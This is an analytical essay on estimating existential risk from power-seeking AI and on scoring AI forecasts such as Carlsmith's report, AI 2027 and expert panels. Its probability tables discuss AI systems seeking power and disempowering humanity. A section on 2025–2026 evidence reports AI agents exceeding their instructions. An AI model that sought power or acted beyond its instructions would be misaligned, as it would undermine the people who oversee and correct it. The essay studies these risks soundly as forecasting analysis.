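Open Philanthropy asked for outside reviews. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) lists twelve reviewers, including Aschenbrenner, Kokotajlo and Lifland. The company Good Judgment then had a panel of superforecasters estimate the same steps. The table gives the panel's median estimates from May 2023.

| Reviewer | 1. Feasible | 2. Incentives | 3. Hard to align | 4. Great damage | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Overall |
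|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| *Original report* | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | None given | 2% |
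| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| *Superforecasters* | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | Over 99% | 50% | None given | Over 80% | Far below 1% | Far below 0.1% | Below 0.001% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

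The twelfth reviewer, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used a shorter version of the argument and gave over 77 per cent.

The reviewers mostly agreed that there would be strong incentives to build such systems (the second step). They disagreed most about whether the systems would be hard to align (the third) and whether people could stop them (the fifth). Eight reviewers other than Thorstad gave a probability for every step. In a simplified calculation on a logarithmic scale, the third and fifth steps each account for about a quarter of the variation in the product of their probabilities, the first for a fifth, and the second for almost none. Thorstad's answers also differ from the others' mainly on the third and fifth steps.

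The superforecasters' medians for the first three steps multiply to 42 per cent, against Carlsmith's 21, but their medians for the last three multiply to 0.5 per cent, against his 25. They thought it fairly likely that dangerous systems would be tempting to deploy, but very unlikely that such systems would end up in control. Carlsmith replied that their written arguments had not changed his mind much, though he did become somewhat more sceptical of his own reasoning. He also said that the sixth step is largely an ethical question, on which forecasting skill matters little. Replacing their 40 per cent on that step with his 95 would raise their estimate for all six steps only from 0.2 to 0.5 per cent.

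Estimates for individual steps can also go out of date quickly. In his review, Aschenbrenner gave a 25 per cent chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070. Three years later, in *Situational Awareness*, he thought AGI plausible by 2027. APS systems and AGI are different milestones, but changing the 25 per cent to 95 per cent and leaving his other estimates alone would raise his overall estimate from 0.5 to 2 per cent.

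### Whether long chains push the answer down

A common objection is that anyone can make an event look improbable by dividing it into enough stages. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50 per cent chance at each, or about 2 per cent overall. Once Trump had passed four of them, the same estimates implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put his chance at 74 per cent.

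Multiplying correct conditional probabilities always gives the right answer, so the complaint is about the numbers people put in. According to Yudkowsky, people do not raise the probabilities of later stages enough after assuming that the earlier ones happened. They also forget that other routes may lead to the same outcome, and they avoid probabilities near 100 per cent, so every added stage lowers the result.

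A simplified example with invented numbers shows how large the first error can be. A modeller thinks the world is equally likely to turn out careful or careless about AI. Three things must go wrong for a catastrophe, and each has a 10 per cent chance in a careful world and a 70 per cent chance in a careless one. Before anything has happened, each failure has a probability of 40 per cent, and multiplying three of those gives 6.4 per cent. The correct figure is the average of the two worlds:

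0.5 × 0.1³ + 0.5 × 0.7³ = 17.2%

Two failures would be strong evidence that the world is careless, so a modeller who imagines having seen both should put the probability of a third at 69 per cent instead of 40. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) makes a related point about models in which catastrophe happens only if several layers of defence all fail. For someone with no particular view about the layers, the dependence between them makes catastrophe more likely than it first appears.

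Carlsmith knew of the objection and tried to make each probability conditional on the earlier steps, which is one reason his fourth step is as high as 65 per cent. He also rewrote the argument with three steps, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. This is only weak evidence that the number of steps didn't affect his estimate, because he was already used to thinking in terms of six steps.

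In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares put 85, 95 and 95 per cent on the same three steps, which multiply to 77 per cent. Even that seemed a bit low to him, because he suspected he had not fully allowed for the fallacy and because some disasters would not fit the three steps. For example, someone might accidentally deploy a dangerous system that did not look attractive to deploy. Carlsmith accepts that such routes exist and would add a percentage point or two for them. Kokotajlo's probabilities for his six steps multiply to 44 per cent, but his overall estimate is 65 per cent.

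The modeller also chooses how to divide the argument into steps. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) covers much of the same argument but adds a precondition, that some AI systems will know what they are and whether they are in training or in use. A forecaster who gives no step more than 90 per cent can reach at most 53 per cent with six steps and 28 per cent with twelve.

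Multiplying the probabilities of the steps needed for survival, rather than those needed for catastrophe, reverses the bias. Soares and Lifland both wanted more attention to what has to go right for humanity to survive. If survival takes five successes and a cautious forecaster gives each one 80 per cent, the chance of failure is 67 per cent. Carlsmith published a version in positive terms, but he only restated each step as its opposite, so that any one of them would be enough for safety. That version gave the same answer as the original and did not test an argument in which survival requires several successes.

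The survey in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* gives a rough measure of the effect. Bates asked 42 readers of forums about AI risk for six conditional probabilities much like Carlsmith's, assuming that someone builds human-level AI, and also asked them for the overall risk directly. The average direct answer was 23.2 per cent, while multiplying the average answers for the six steps gave 18.7 per cent. Among the 14 respondents who called themselves experts, the figures were 39.1 and 29.6 per cent. Multiplying the steps therefore gave a risk a fifth to a quarter lower than the direct answer, far too small a difference to explain the gap between Carlsmith and Soares. However, the same people gave both kinds of answer and may have tried to make them consistent.

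The superforecasters' figures differ more, with an overall median of 1 per cent and a product of step medians of 0.2 per cent. The median forecaster on one step need not be the median forecaster on the next, so the product of medians may not match anyone's opinion, and a fivefold gap can arise even if no individual falls for the fallacy.

Jeff Kaufman also thought Yudkowsky had gone too far. Yudkowsky's worst example was Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death for later revival, would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman replied that all his probabilities were conditional and that he had left out other routes to success because they seemed much less likely. He wanted to see how often the method had failed in practice before anyone called it a fallacy. A participant in a forecasting tournament recalled that its top forecasters used the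 method all the time. Carlsmith adds that guessing the overall probability directly can hide how many separate things have to happen.

### Whether the steps are too generous

Other critics think Carlsmith's probabilities for the individual steps are far too high. The philosopher David Thorstad put the third step at 0.1 per cent and the fifth at 0.5 per cent, which brings his estimate of the overall risk to about one in five million. In his review he asked for a more positive argument for instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will all find power useful and therefore seek it. Some researchers have tried to prove versions of this idea mathematically. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to such theorems and applies them to two of the best-known models.

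Less extreme reviewers had similar doubts about the third step. Garfinkel thought it plausible that developers could simply select for systems that do not seek power, and he distrusted comparisons with human evolution. Wallace suspected that nobody could build an APS system without first understanding its goals fairly well. If so, developers would have largely solved alignment by the time the systems existed, and they would gain the two abilities that the third step separates at about the same time.

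Carlsmith has since conceded part of this, acknowledging that he gave little attention in his report to how an AI that is not yet all-powerful would weigh the possible gains from seizing power against the chance of failing. For many sets of goals, the attempt might not be worthwhile. This weakens the inference from "power is useful" to "the system will seize it", so it is directly relevant to the fourth and fifth steps.

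The concession does not justify an estimate as low as 0.1 per cent. That would require near-certainty that building aligned systems will not be much harder than building systems that merely look safe, and criticism of an argument for a claim is not such strong evidence against the claim. A small chance that the reasoning is wrong would also outweigh so low an estimate, as in Ord and colleagues' one-in-a-billion example. A 1 per cent chance that Carlsmith's original 5 per cent is right would by itself contribute 0.05 percentage points to the total.

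### Single values and distributions

So far every step has had a single value, although nobody is sure of any of them. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) showed in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* how misleading using single values can be in another field. The paradox is that the galaxy has so many stars that it ought to contain other civilisations, yet nobody has seen any sign of one.

In its simplest example, "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" multiplies nine factors to get the chance of a civilisation arising at any one star. Each factor could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2, with every value equally likely. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for all nine gives a chance of one in a billion, or an average of 100 civilisations among 100 billion stars. The chance of an empty galaxy is then about 4 × 10^−44. But in a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws each factor at random from its range, 21 per cent of galaxies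 are empty. A few low draws are enough to make the product tiny, and high draws cannot make up for them because no factor can exceed 0.2.

Using the midpoints did not bias the average. If the factors are independent, the mean of their product equals the product of their means:

mean(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) = mean(p₁) × mean(p₂) × … × mean(pₙ)

Both methods therefore give an average of 100 civilisations, but the median in the random draws is only about 9. The mean is higher because a minority of galaxies are very crowded. In a fuller model, with ranges based on current science, Sandberg and colleagues found a mean of 27 million civilisations and a median of 0.32. The mean does not show whether the galaxy is likely to be empty, which was the question.

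Bates applied the method to AI risk in 2022. He simulated 5,000 forecasters, drawing the answer to each step from a randomly chosen respondent. Just over half of the simulated forecasters had a risk estimate below 3 per cent, while about one in twenty had an estimate of 50 per cent or more. Bates gave a headline figure of 1.6 per cent, compared with 18.7 per cent from multiplying the average answers for each step, and concluded that the world is probably low-risk.

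Most of that fall comes from the choice of average. The 1.6 per cent is a geometric mean of the odds, which gives very low values a lot of weight, while the ordinary mean of the same 5,000 results is 9.6 per cent. The rest of the fall comes from combining answers from different respondents. Multiplying each person's own six answers together first gives an ordinary mean of 17.3 per cent and a geometric mean of 2.3 per cent.

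Mixing different people's answers lowers the mean because each person's answers are related. Kokotajlo's steps multiply to 44 per cent and Garfinkel's to 0.4 per cent, so the average of the two products is 22 per cent. Averaging their values at each step and then multiplying gives 7.7 per cent. This second method assumes that the world might match Kokotajlo's view on one step and Garfinkel's on the next. But each has a general view of how hard AI is to control, which affects several of his answers. If one of these views is right, averaging the products is the better method. Bates found only limited correlation between the survey answers and thought independence was a reasonable assumption, but acknowledged that the method is very sensitive to it.

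### Which average a decision needs

The overall estimates from the twelve people who reviewed Carlsmith's report also have a mean (about 17 per cent) far above their median (about 3 per cent). Someone who trusts all twelve equally could quote either figure, and the two would support quite different policies.

For most decisions about reducing risk, the mean is the right one. Suppose a planner thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the risk of catastrophe is 1 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance that it is 50 per cent. The median risk is 1 per cent and the mean is

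0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%

A safety measure that halves the risk then removes 2.95 percentage points on average. A planner who used the median would expect it to remove half a point, and might reject a worthwhile measure. The number of civilisations in a galaxy can take many values, but a catastrophe either happens or does not, so the planner's probability of catastrophe is the mean risk.

The spread is useful when the planner can learn more before acting. Suppose the measure's cost is equivalent to 2 percentage points of risk. Buying it now gives an average net gain of 0.95 points. If research first showed which case is real, the planner would buy the measure only in the high-risk case, and the average net gain would rise to 2.3 points, so the research is worth up to 1.35 points. This supports Bates's recommendation that funders spend more on finding out whether the risk is high or low,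 even if one rejects the 1.6 per cent figure.

The mean's drawback is that it depends heavily on the highest estimates. Kokotajlo's and Soares's estimates make up about 70 per cent of the reviewers' total, and without them the mean falls from 17 to 6 per cent. Before using a mean, a planner has to decide how much weight the most worried forecasters deserve. A median largely avoids that decision, but it ignores how high those forecasters' estimates are.

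### What the evidence of 2025 and 2026 changes

Progress in AI most clearly affects the estimates for the first two steps. AI agents already finish week-long software tasks, and several forecasters expect AI to match human AI researchers within a year or two, so 65 per cent looks too low for feasibility by 2070. The scale of investment in AI also suggests strong incentives to build capable agents. But even if both steps were certain, multiplying Carlsmith's other four values would give only 9.9 per cent.

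Those four values may change, because they partly depend on when the systems arrive. Carlsmith noted that 50 years is a long time to make progress on alignment, and Soares would be much more hopeful if human-level AI came after 2070. An early arrival leaves less time for that work. If it raised the probability of the third step from 40 to 60 per cent, the total would be 14.8 per cent. The first step covers only whether something happens by a deadline, so the product leaves this effect out unless the forecaster adjusts the later steps.

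Observed misbehaviour is harder to interpret. In 2026, several developers disclosed cases in which AI agents exceeded their instructions. These cases support the third step because they show that systems can look good enough to deploy and still have faults that testing missed. But they are also what Carlsmith calls warning shots, smaller failures that prompt companies and governments to act. He put the probability of the fourth step below 100% partly because he expected many of them. Kokotajlo doubted that suitable warnings would come, and Soares doubted that people would respond to them adequately. The disclosed cases caused far less than $1 trillion of damage, so they do not settle the fourth step, and they provide almost no evidence on the fifth.

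Evidence of commercial pressure is incomplete in the same way. Anthropic's revenue shows how much a developer can earn by deploying capable systems. Carlsmith expected less responsible companies to deploy risky systems first and others to follow to avoid falling behind. High revenue makes this pattern more plausible but does not show that a company would release a system it believed to be dangerous.

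Nobody can yet score the final estimates, and reaching 2070 without a catastrophe would not settle which was better. Carlsmith's original estimate gave that outcome a 95 per cent chance and Soares's gave it about 23 per cent, so it would favour Carlsmith's by only about four to one. Many of the individual steps are no easier to score. Carlsmith says he did not word them precisely enough for a prediction market, and two informed people could disagree for years about whether safe systems are "much harder" to build. The later steps are also conditional on the earlier ones, so nobody can check an estimate of the fifth unless AI systems have already done $1 trillion of damage.

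## Scoring a forecast before its target date

Some of Carlsmith's later steps may never be checkable, but forecasts of AI progress usually imply something about the years before their target date, so people can score them early. They can grade a forecast's inputs or intermediate predictions, measure how fast events move along its predicted path, or compare it with a trend line or a panel of experts. Any of these methods can give a misleading score.

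### Inputs and intermediate predictions

Inputs are the easiest part to score because analysts regularly measure growth rates and prices. Cotra got spending and hardware prices about right, but in the simplified example her one bad input, algorithmic progress, moved the forecast date by about nine years. A fair score therefore has to weight each input by its effect on the date. Even if all her growth rates had been correct, her estimate of the training requirement would still be untested.

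If a forecaster has made intermediate predictions, checking them tests more of the model. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making predictions at all, but asks for more precise ones and for some that cover the period before powerful AI arrives. *AI 2027* did better, with a detailed narrative and 15 numerical predictions that its authors could grade for 2025.

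A count of hits means little unless the reader knows how hard the predictions were. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, grades its own forecasts by published rules. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a hit rate of 48 per cent, or 57 per cent with half credit for partial hits. That record would be excellent if the forecasts were long shots but poor if they were nearly certain to come true. Lifland and Kokotajlo acknowledge the same problem in their grading of *AI 2027*. The scenario described a company training its model to follow a written specification, which was already happening at publication, and they call this an easy prediction. Their forecast of the race between companies was less accurate. They expected rivals to be 3 to 9 months behind the leader, but found a gap of about 0 to 2 months between the top American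 companies.

Loose wording also gives the grader more discretion. In the scenario, coding agents take instructions through Slack or Teams. Lifland and Kokotajlo did not find especially heavy use of either, but thought the prediction was correct in spirit because people were using agents more autonomously. A grader can limit this discretion by stating in advance what evidence would change each verdict. A two-year scorecard (2026) of Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* does so for eight major predictions. It rates three as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade, and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong.

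### The pace of AI 2027

A pace score reduces many predictions to one number. If a scenario reaches some level a months after publication and the real world reaches it after b months, then in simplified form

pace = a / b

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review, found that the scenario's predictions for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, about a month late. The scenario appeared at the start of April, so five months of predicted events took six months, a pace of 83 per cent. If that pace held, the delay would grow to about four months for events the scenario places at the start of 2027.

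Lifland and Kokotajlo's own grading in February 2026 gave a lower figure, about 65 per cent. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, was predicted to rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months late, but its annualised revenue was about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. The overall figure depends on how one averages such results.

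| Way of combining the results | Pace |
|---|---|
| Averages over categories of prediction | 58–66% |
| Mean of the 15 individual predictions | 75% |
| Median of the 15 individual predictions | 84% |

Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. In a simplified example with invented scores, progress in those seven areas is 95 per cent of what was predicted and progress in the other eight is 57.5 per cent, so the mean of all 15 is 75 per cent. If computing power instead counts as one of five equal categories, the average falls to 65 per cent. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer to average over categories, although doing so lowered their own score. They have a sensible reason, which is that they are much less sure what a given amount of computing power can achieve than how much of it there will be.

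The score depends just as much on which path the forecast is judged by. METR's 80 per cent time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of *AI 2027* when compared with a typical run of the timelines model that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027. The figure was 0.66 when compared with the curve on the team's published graph, which contained an error. The typical run and a path that the team drew with its newer model are both meant to represent progress at the scenario's speed, but for the end of 2026 the typical run gives a horizon of about three working weeks and the newer path gives about a year.

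Grading a forecast by level can also give a very different impression from grading it by date. One simplified forecast path starts at a horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025 and reaches three working weeks at the end of 2026, with each doubling taking 10 per cent less time than the last. It gives a horizon of about 75 hours in November 2026. The rough estimate of the real horizon for that month is 8 hours, about a ninth of the forecast, which looks like a serious failure. But the path passes 8 hours in May 2026, so the real horizon was only six months late, having grown at about 70 per cent of the forecast pace.

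In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues raised the overall figure to between 70 and 90 per cent, depending on the metrics and the averaging method. Some of the rise reflects events, particularly fast revenue growth. But the team also changed what it graded, so the February and August figures don't measure the same thing. It dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the disappointing SWE-bench score, and the computing predictions for late 2025, which had mostly gone well. It also graded public and internal uplift separately.

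The team's largest error in August was on public attention to AI, which did not increase in the survey it had chosen as its measure. The team thought AI had plainly become more prominent and wondered whether the survey was a poor measure. A reader replied that the team's impression came disproportionately from people who react to AI news. Another suggestion was to leave the item out because public awareness does not affect the speed of AI progress. That is a good argument, but it came after the result was known, and accepting it would have raised the score.

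These choices affect the forecast date. The team calculates that the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at a pace of 75 per cent and in early 2028 at 60 per cent. Both dates are consistent with a scenario that reaches this milestone about 20 months after publication. On that basis, 90 per cent gives February 2027 and 70 per cent gives August 2027, so the range in the August grading corresponds to a six-month difference in the forecast date.

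The scenario was faster than the forecasters' median expectations, so a pace below 100 per cent does not show that they were too optimistic. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030. The scenario reaches one in 23 months, and the middle of 2030 was 63 months away, so his median implies a pace of 37 per cent. The lowest overall grade was well above that.

### Behind schedule and ahead of it

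In November 2026, the team used METR's assessment of Anthropic to estimate that AI's contribution to research speed was five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, it had found that events were running behind the scenario. Both findings can be true because a pace score averages over the whole period since April 2025, while METR estimated the current speed.

In an invented example, a plan calls for 1 unit of progress a month for 12 months and 1.5 units a month for the next 7. Actual progress is 0.7 units a month for the first 12 months and 1.7 for the next 7. After 19 months, total progress is 20.3 units against a planned 22.5, or 90 per cent of the plan, but the current rate is 13 per cent faster than planned. If both rates held, total progress would catch up with the plan in another 11 months, whereas a forecaster who simply extended the 90 per cent would predict that it stays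 behind.

*AI 2027*'s forecast and the team's estimate from METR's figures also measure different quantities. The forecast was that AI would speed up software research 1.9-fold by the end of 2026, whereas the estimate of 1.7-fold applies to all AI progress, including the part that comes from more computing power. If software accounts for half of progress, a 1.9-fold speedup in software research speeds up the whole by 1 + 0.5 × 0.9, or 1.45-fold, which is lower than the 1.7-fold estimate.

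The conclusion that progress is ahead of schedule also depends on METR's central estimate. At the low end of METR's range, the AI-driven speed-up would be 1 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 1.24-fold, which is behind the scenario.

### Surveys, tournaments and panels

Forecasters who relied on judgement have left a clearer record, because many of their questions have resolved. In a survey by AI Digest, 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their answers with what happened. Many respondents also gave ranges they thought had an 80 per cent chance of containing the answer.

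| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges that contained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, research engineering | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software faults | 72% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 73% | 86% |
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 41% | 77% |
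| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The benchmark forecasts were good on the whole, but the revenue forecast was only about half the actual figure, partly because the starting value relied on an old figure for OpenAI. Epoch AI calculates that the starting value would have been $6.4 billion with a current figure. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion from that corrected start, but it grew 4.8-fold. The respondents were not sceptics about AI, since half of them expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030.

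The accuracy of respondents' 2025 predictions had little relation to their longer forecasts. Those who expected such machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 produced a similar result over a longer period. It gathered forecasts from 169 domain experts and superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have resolved. Three of these were about AI benchmark scores, and a fourth was about AI achieving a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes of these four questions a probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent. For the gold medal, which AI achieved in July 2025, superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3 per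 cent and experts 8.6 per cent.

Both groups expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines actually removed. General skepticism about new technology therefore cannot explain why both groups made the opposite mistake on AI. People's accuracy on the resolved questions also had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risk.

The institute now runs a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *Wave 2* (LEAP, 2025) describes a round in August and September 2025 in which 277 experts took part. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These problems are among the most famous in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated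 solution to one of them, with a computer-checked proof.

When an event happens early, the timing is evidence about the forecast, though it doesn't make a forecast of 60 per cent wrong. If the chance had been the same every year, 60 per cent over 15 years would mean about 6 per cent in the first year.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of such forecasts, including Todd's own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. As a LEAP panellist, Todd predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. AI had reached 94 per cent by September 2026.

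Todd blames two mistakes. One was placing forecasts halfway between the faster trend that began in 2024 and the older, slower one. The other was judging gains from low scores in percentage points, when going from 2 to 4 per cent can take about as much progress as going from 10 to 20.

Todd's verdict covers a period in which progress sped up, so it does not show that forecasters always expect too little. Even then, the AI Digest respondents overestimated public concern about AI. Open Philanthropy (2023) also cites a 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, which found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasts were biased towards faster progress. Correcting today's forecasts by the average error of 2025 and 2026 would assume that the acceleration continues.

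Surveys also have problems. According to a note on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its report after titotal analysed an error in how it had presented one question. That question involved predicting other people's judgements as well as the future. A panel's median also doesn't represent a shared view. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the other half comes from each expert's own uncertainty.

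### Models against judgement and trend lines

Forecasts of METR's 80 per cent horizon are the closest thing to a direct comparison on a single question. The first four rows of the table are simplified calculations that start from the 15-minute horizon of March 2025 and assume no speed-up from AI.

| Method | Forecast for late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Trend since 2019, doubling every 7 months | 1.8 hours |
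| Trend since 2024, doubling every 3.5 months | 13 hours |
| *AI 2027* timelines model, exponential curve | 5.4 hours |
| *AI 2027* timelines model, superexponential curve | 12 hours |
| Most LEAP forecasts, as Todd reports them | 3 hours |
| Todd | 6 hours |

If the outcome is about 8 hours, both of the model's curves are off by a factor of 1.5 and the typical panellist's forecast by a factor of 2.7, although the panel had several months more data. Todd's judgement was closer than either curve. The trend lines fall on both sides of the result, so extending the trend would have been good or bad advice depending on the starting year. An outcome of 4 hours, the lower estimate, now looks less likely, because Todd reports that the horizon had already passed 3 hours in April.

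A crude trend line predicted AI companies' revenue best. *AI 2027* projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of 2026, and they had reached $100 billion by July. Aschenbrenner's trend line, which doubles OpenAI's February 2024 revenue of $2 billion a year every six months, gives $72 billion for September 2026. But that rule came from a single half-year of growth at one company, and few people would remember it if it had failed.

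The scenario's forecast of 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified for mid-2025 was 10.5 points too high, while assuming no change would have been 2.5 points too low. But on all five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey, the median forecast was closer to the outcome than an assumption of no change would have been.

The Forecasting Research Institute made the only systematic comparison of forecasts with simple rules. In its tournament, individual forecasters were no more accurate than assuming no change or extrapolating the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still did not beat extrapolation. These results cover all 38 resolved questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not happen. They do not show that extrapolation beats forecasters on AI questions, where the hard part is often choosing which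 trend to extrapolate.

Explicit models did better than the typical panellist on one measure and worse than a crude rule on another, so these results don't establish that they beat judgement. The forecasts also date from different months, so some forecasters knew more than others.

Cotra's forecast for the arrival of advanced AI can't be fairly compared with the superforecasters' forecast, because the two use terms with different definitions and neither date has arrived. Cotra's median for transformative AI was about 2050, and *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives 2060 as the year by which superforecasters saw an even chance of "advanced AI".

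Scoring a forecast against current opinion is unreliable because opinion changes. The *AI 2027* timelines model gave Lifland a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, which he moved to 2030 to allow for unknown errors. In August 2026 he thought 2030 looked more accurate than 2028. By November he thought a more advanced milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, was likely in 2027, which makes the model's original date look better than his adjusted one.

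### Selection and self-grading

Well-known forecasts are not a random sample. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* recommends Kokotajlo partly because of a scenario he wrote in 2021, which four years later read like a slightly garbled history of the period. This success is evidence of skill, but weaker evidence than it seems if many people made predictions and readers remember the best. Suppose that 5 per cent of forecasters are highly skilled and have an 80 per cent chance of such a success, while everyone else has a 10 per cent chance. Then only about 30 per cent of those who succeed are highly skilled.

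Failed forecasts are easy to forget. *2025 in AI predictions* collects public predictions, including one that AI would score 75 per cent on a difficult test called Humanity's Last Exam by the end of the year. The best score it lists is 37.2 per cent. A reader who saw only Todd's review would not learn how many predictions like this one failed.

Authors also grade much of this work themselves. Self-grading did not obviously inflate the result for *AI 2027*, since the outside review of 2025 was more generous than the authors were a few months later. But self-assigned grades can seem more authoritative once others repeat them. Todd calls *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts, based partly on the authors' own figure of 70 to 90 per cent.

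Successive forecasts can also use the same data twice. In August, Kokotajlo noted that the *AI 2027* pace score implied about the same date for the Automated Coder as the time-horizon, uplift and revenue methods did, and he moved his forecast a month earlier to account for this. But the pace score is partly an average of growth in time horizons, uplift and revenue, so it adds little independent evidence.

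Frequent revisions also make scoring harder, because a team that publishes several forecasts a year will probably have at least one that later looks good. Anyone scoring a forecast therefore has to name the version, and that version should state a range narrow enough to be wrong. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave Kokotajlo's 80 per cent range for the arrival of the Automated Coder as January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's as June 2027 to October 2070. An arrival in 2035 would count against Kokotajlo's forecast but fall within Lifland's range.

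## Reviewing a model before anyone relies on it

A reviewer can find many of a model's faults on the day it appears, before events allow anyone to score its forecast. In April 2025, anyone who worked through the algebra of the *AI 2027* timelines model could have seen that its superexponential curve reached infinity within four years. The seven checks below are ordered roughly from the model's form to its use. The effort listed for each is a rough estimate for a model of that size, about 300 lines of code.

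| Check | Rough cost | Faults it finds |
|---|---|---|
| Restate the model in equations | Half a day | Unlisted inputs, contradictions, hidden effects of the model's form |
| Compare the text with the code | One or two days | Calculations that the code leaves out or does differently |
| Feed in absurd inputs | An hour | Inputs that have no effect, answers built into the form |
| Run a backcast | A day, or more if data are scarce | Growth rates that contradict the past |
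| Rebuild the model independently | One to several weeks | Coding slips, unclear definitions |
| Match research time to each input's influence | A few hours to rank the inputs, then the research itself | Poorly supported inputs that decide the answer |
| Record what would change the forecast | An hour or two | Forecasts that no evidence can move |

### The checks in order

Lifland and Jurkovic described their timelines model almost entirely in words. titotal used school algebra to turn their rule that each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last into a formula for the time horizon at any date. For 2030, the formula gave a negative number with an imaginary part, because the curve had already passed through infinity. Writing out the equations also shows the reviewer every input. titotal counted nine for the simpler of the two methods, while METR had only eleven data points. titotal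 also noticed that the starting horizon had no range, even though METR's graph showed error bars. Equations can also reveal contradictions between parts of a model. One step of the second method assumed that the horizon was doubling every three months. On the model's own superexponential curve, the horizon had been doubling that fast eight doublings earlier, so by then a doubling should have taken 3 × 0.9^8, or about 1.3 months.

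Comparing the text with the code shows whether the authors ran the model they described. In this case, titotal found that the curve fitted to RE-Bench scores never entered the simulation, and that no part of the code produced the graph the team had been sharing. titotal also suspected that each simulation started from the current date on the user's computer, which would mean the same settings could give different answers on different days. Reviewers also make mistakes at this stage. Lifland had checked titotal's critique for factual errors, but it still wrongly claimed that the write-up left out an input that was in one of its tables, and titotal later apologised.

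The easiest way to check a model is to try absurd inputs. The Reddit user mambo-12345 needed to change only one number to start the horizon at 15 nanoseconds. The inputs should be extreme enough that the answer ought to change. Lifland and Jurkovic tested their assumed maximum score on RE-Bench by trying 1.75 and 2.25 instead of 2.0, and reported that the forecast hardly changed. But the forecast depended on when AI would score 1.5, and both test values were above that. As titotal pointed out, with a maximum of 1.4, AI would never have reached the required score in the model. Lifland had reasons to think high scores were possible, but his test could not have shown how much the forecast depended on that belief.

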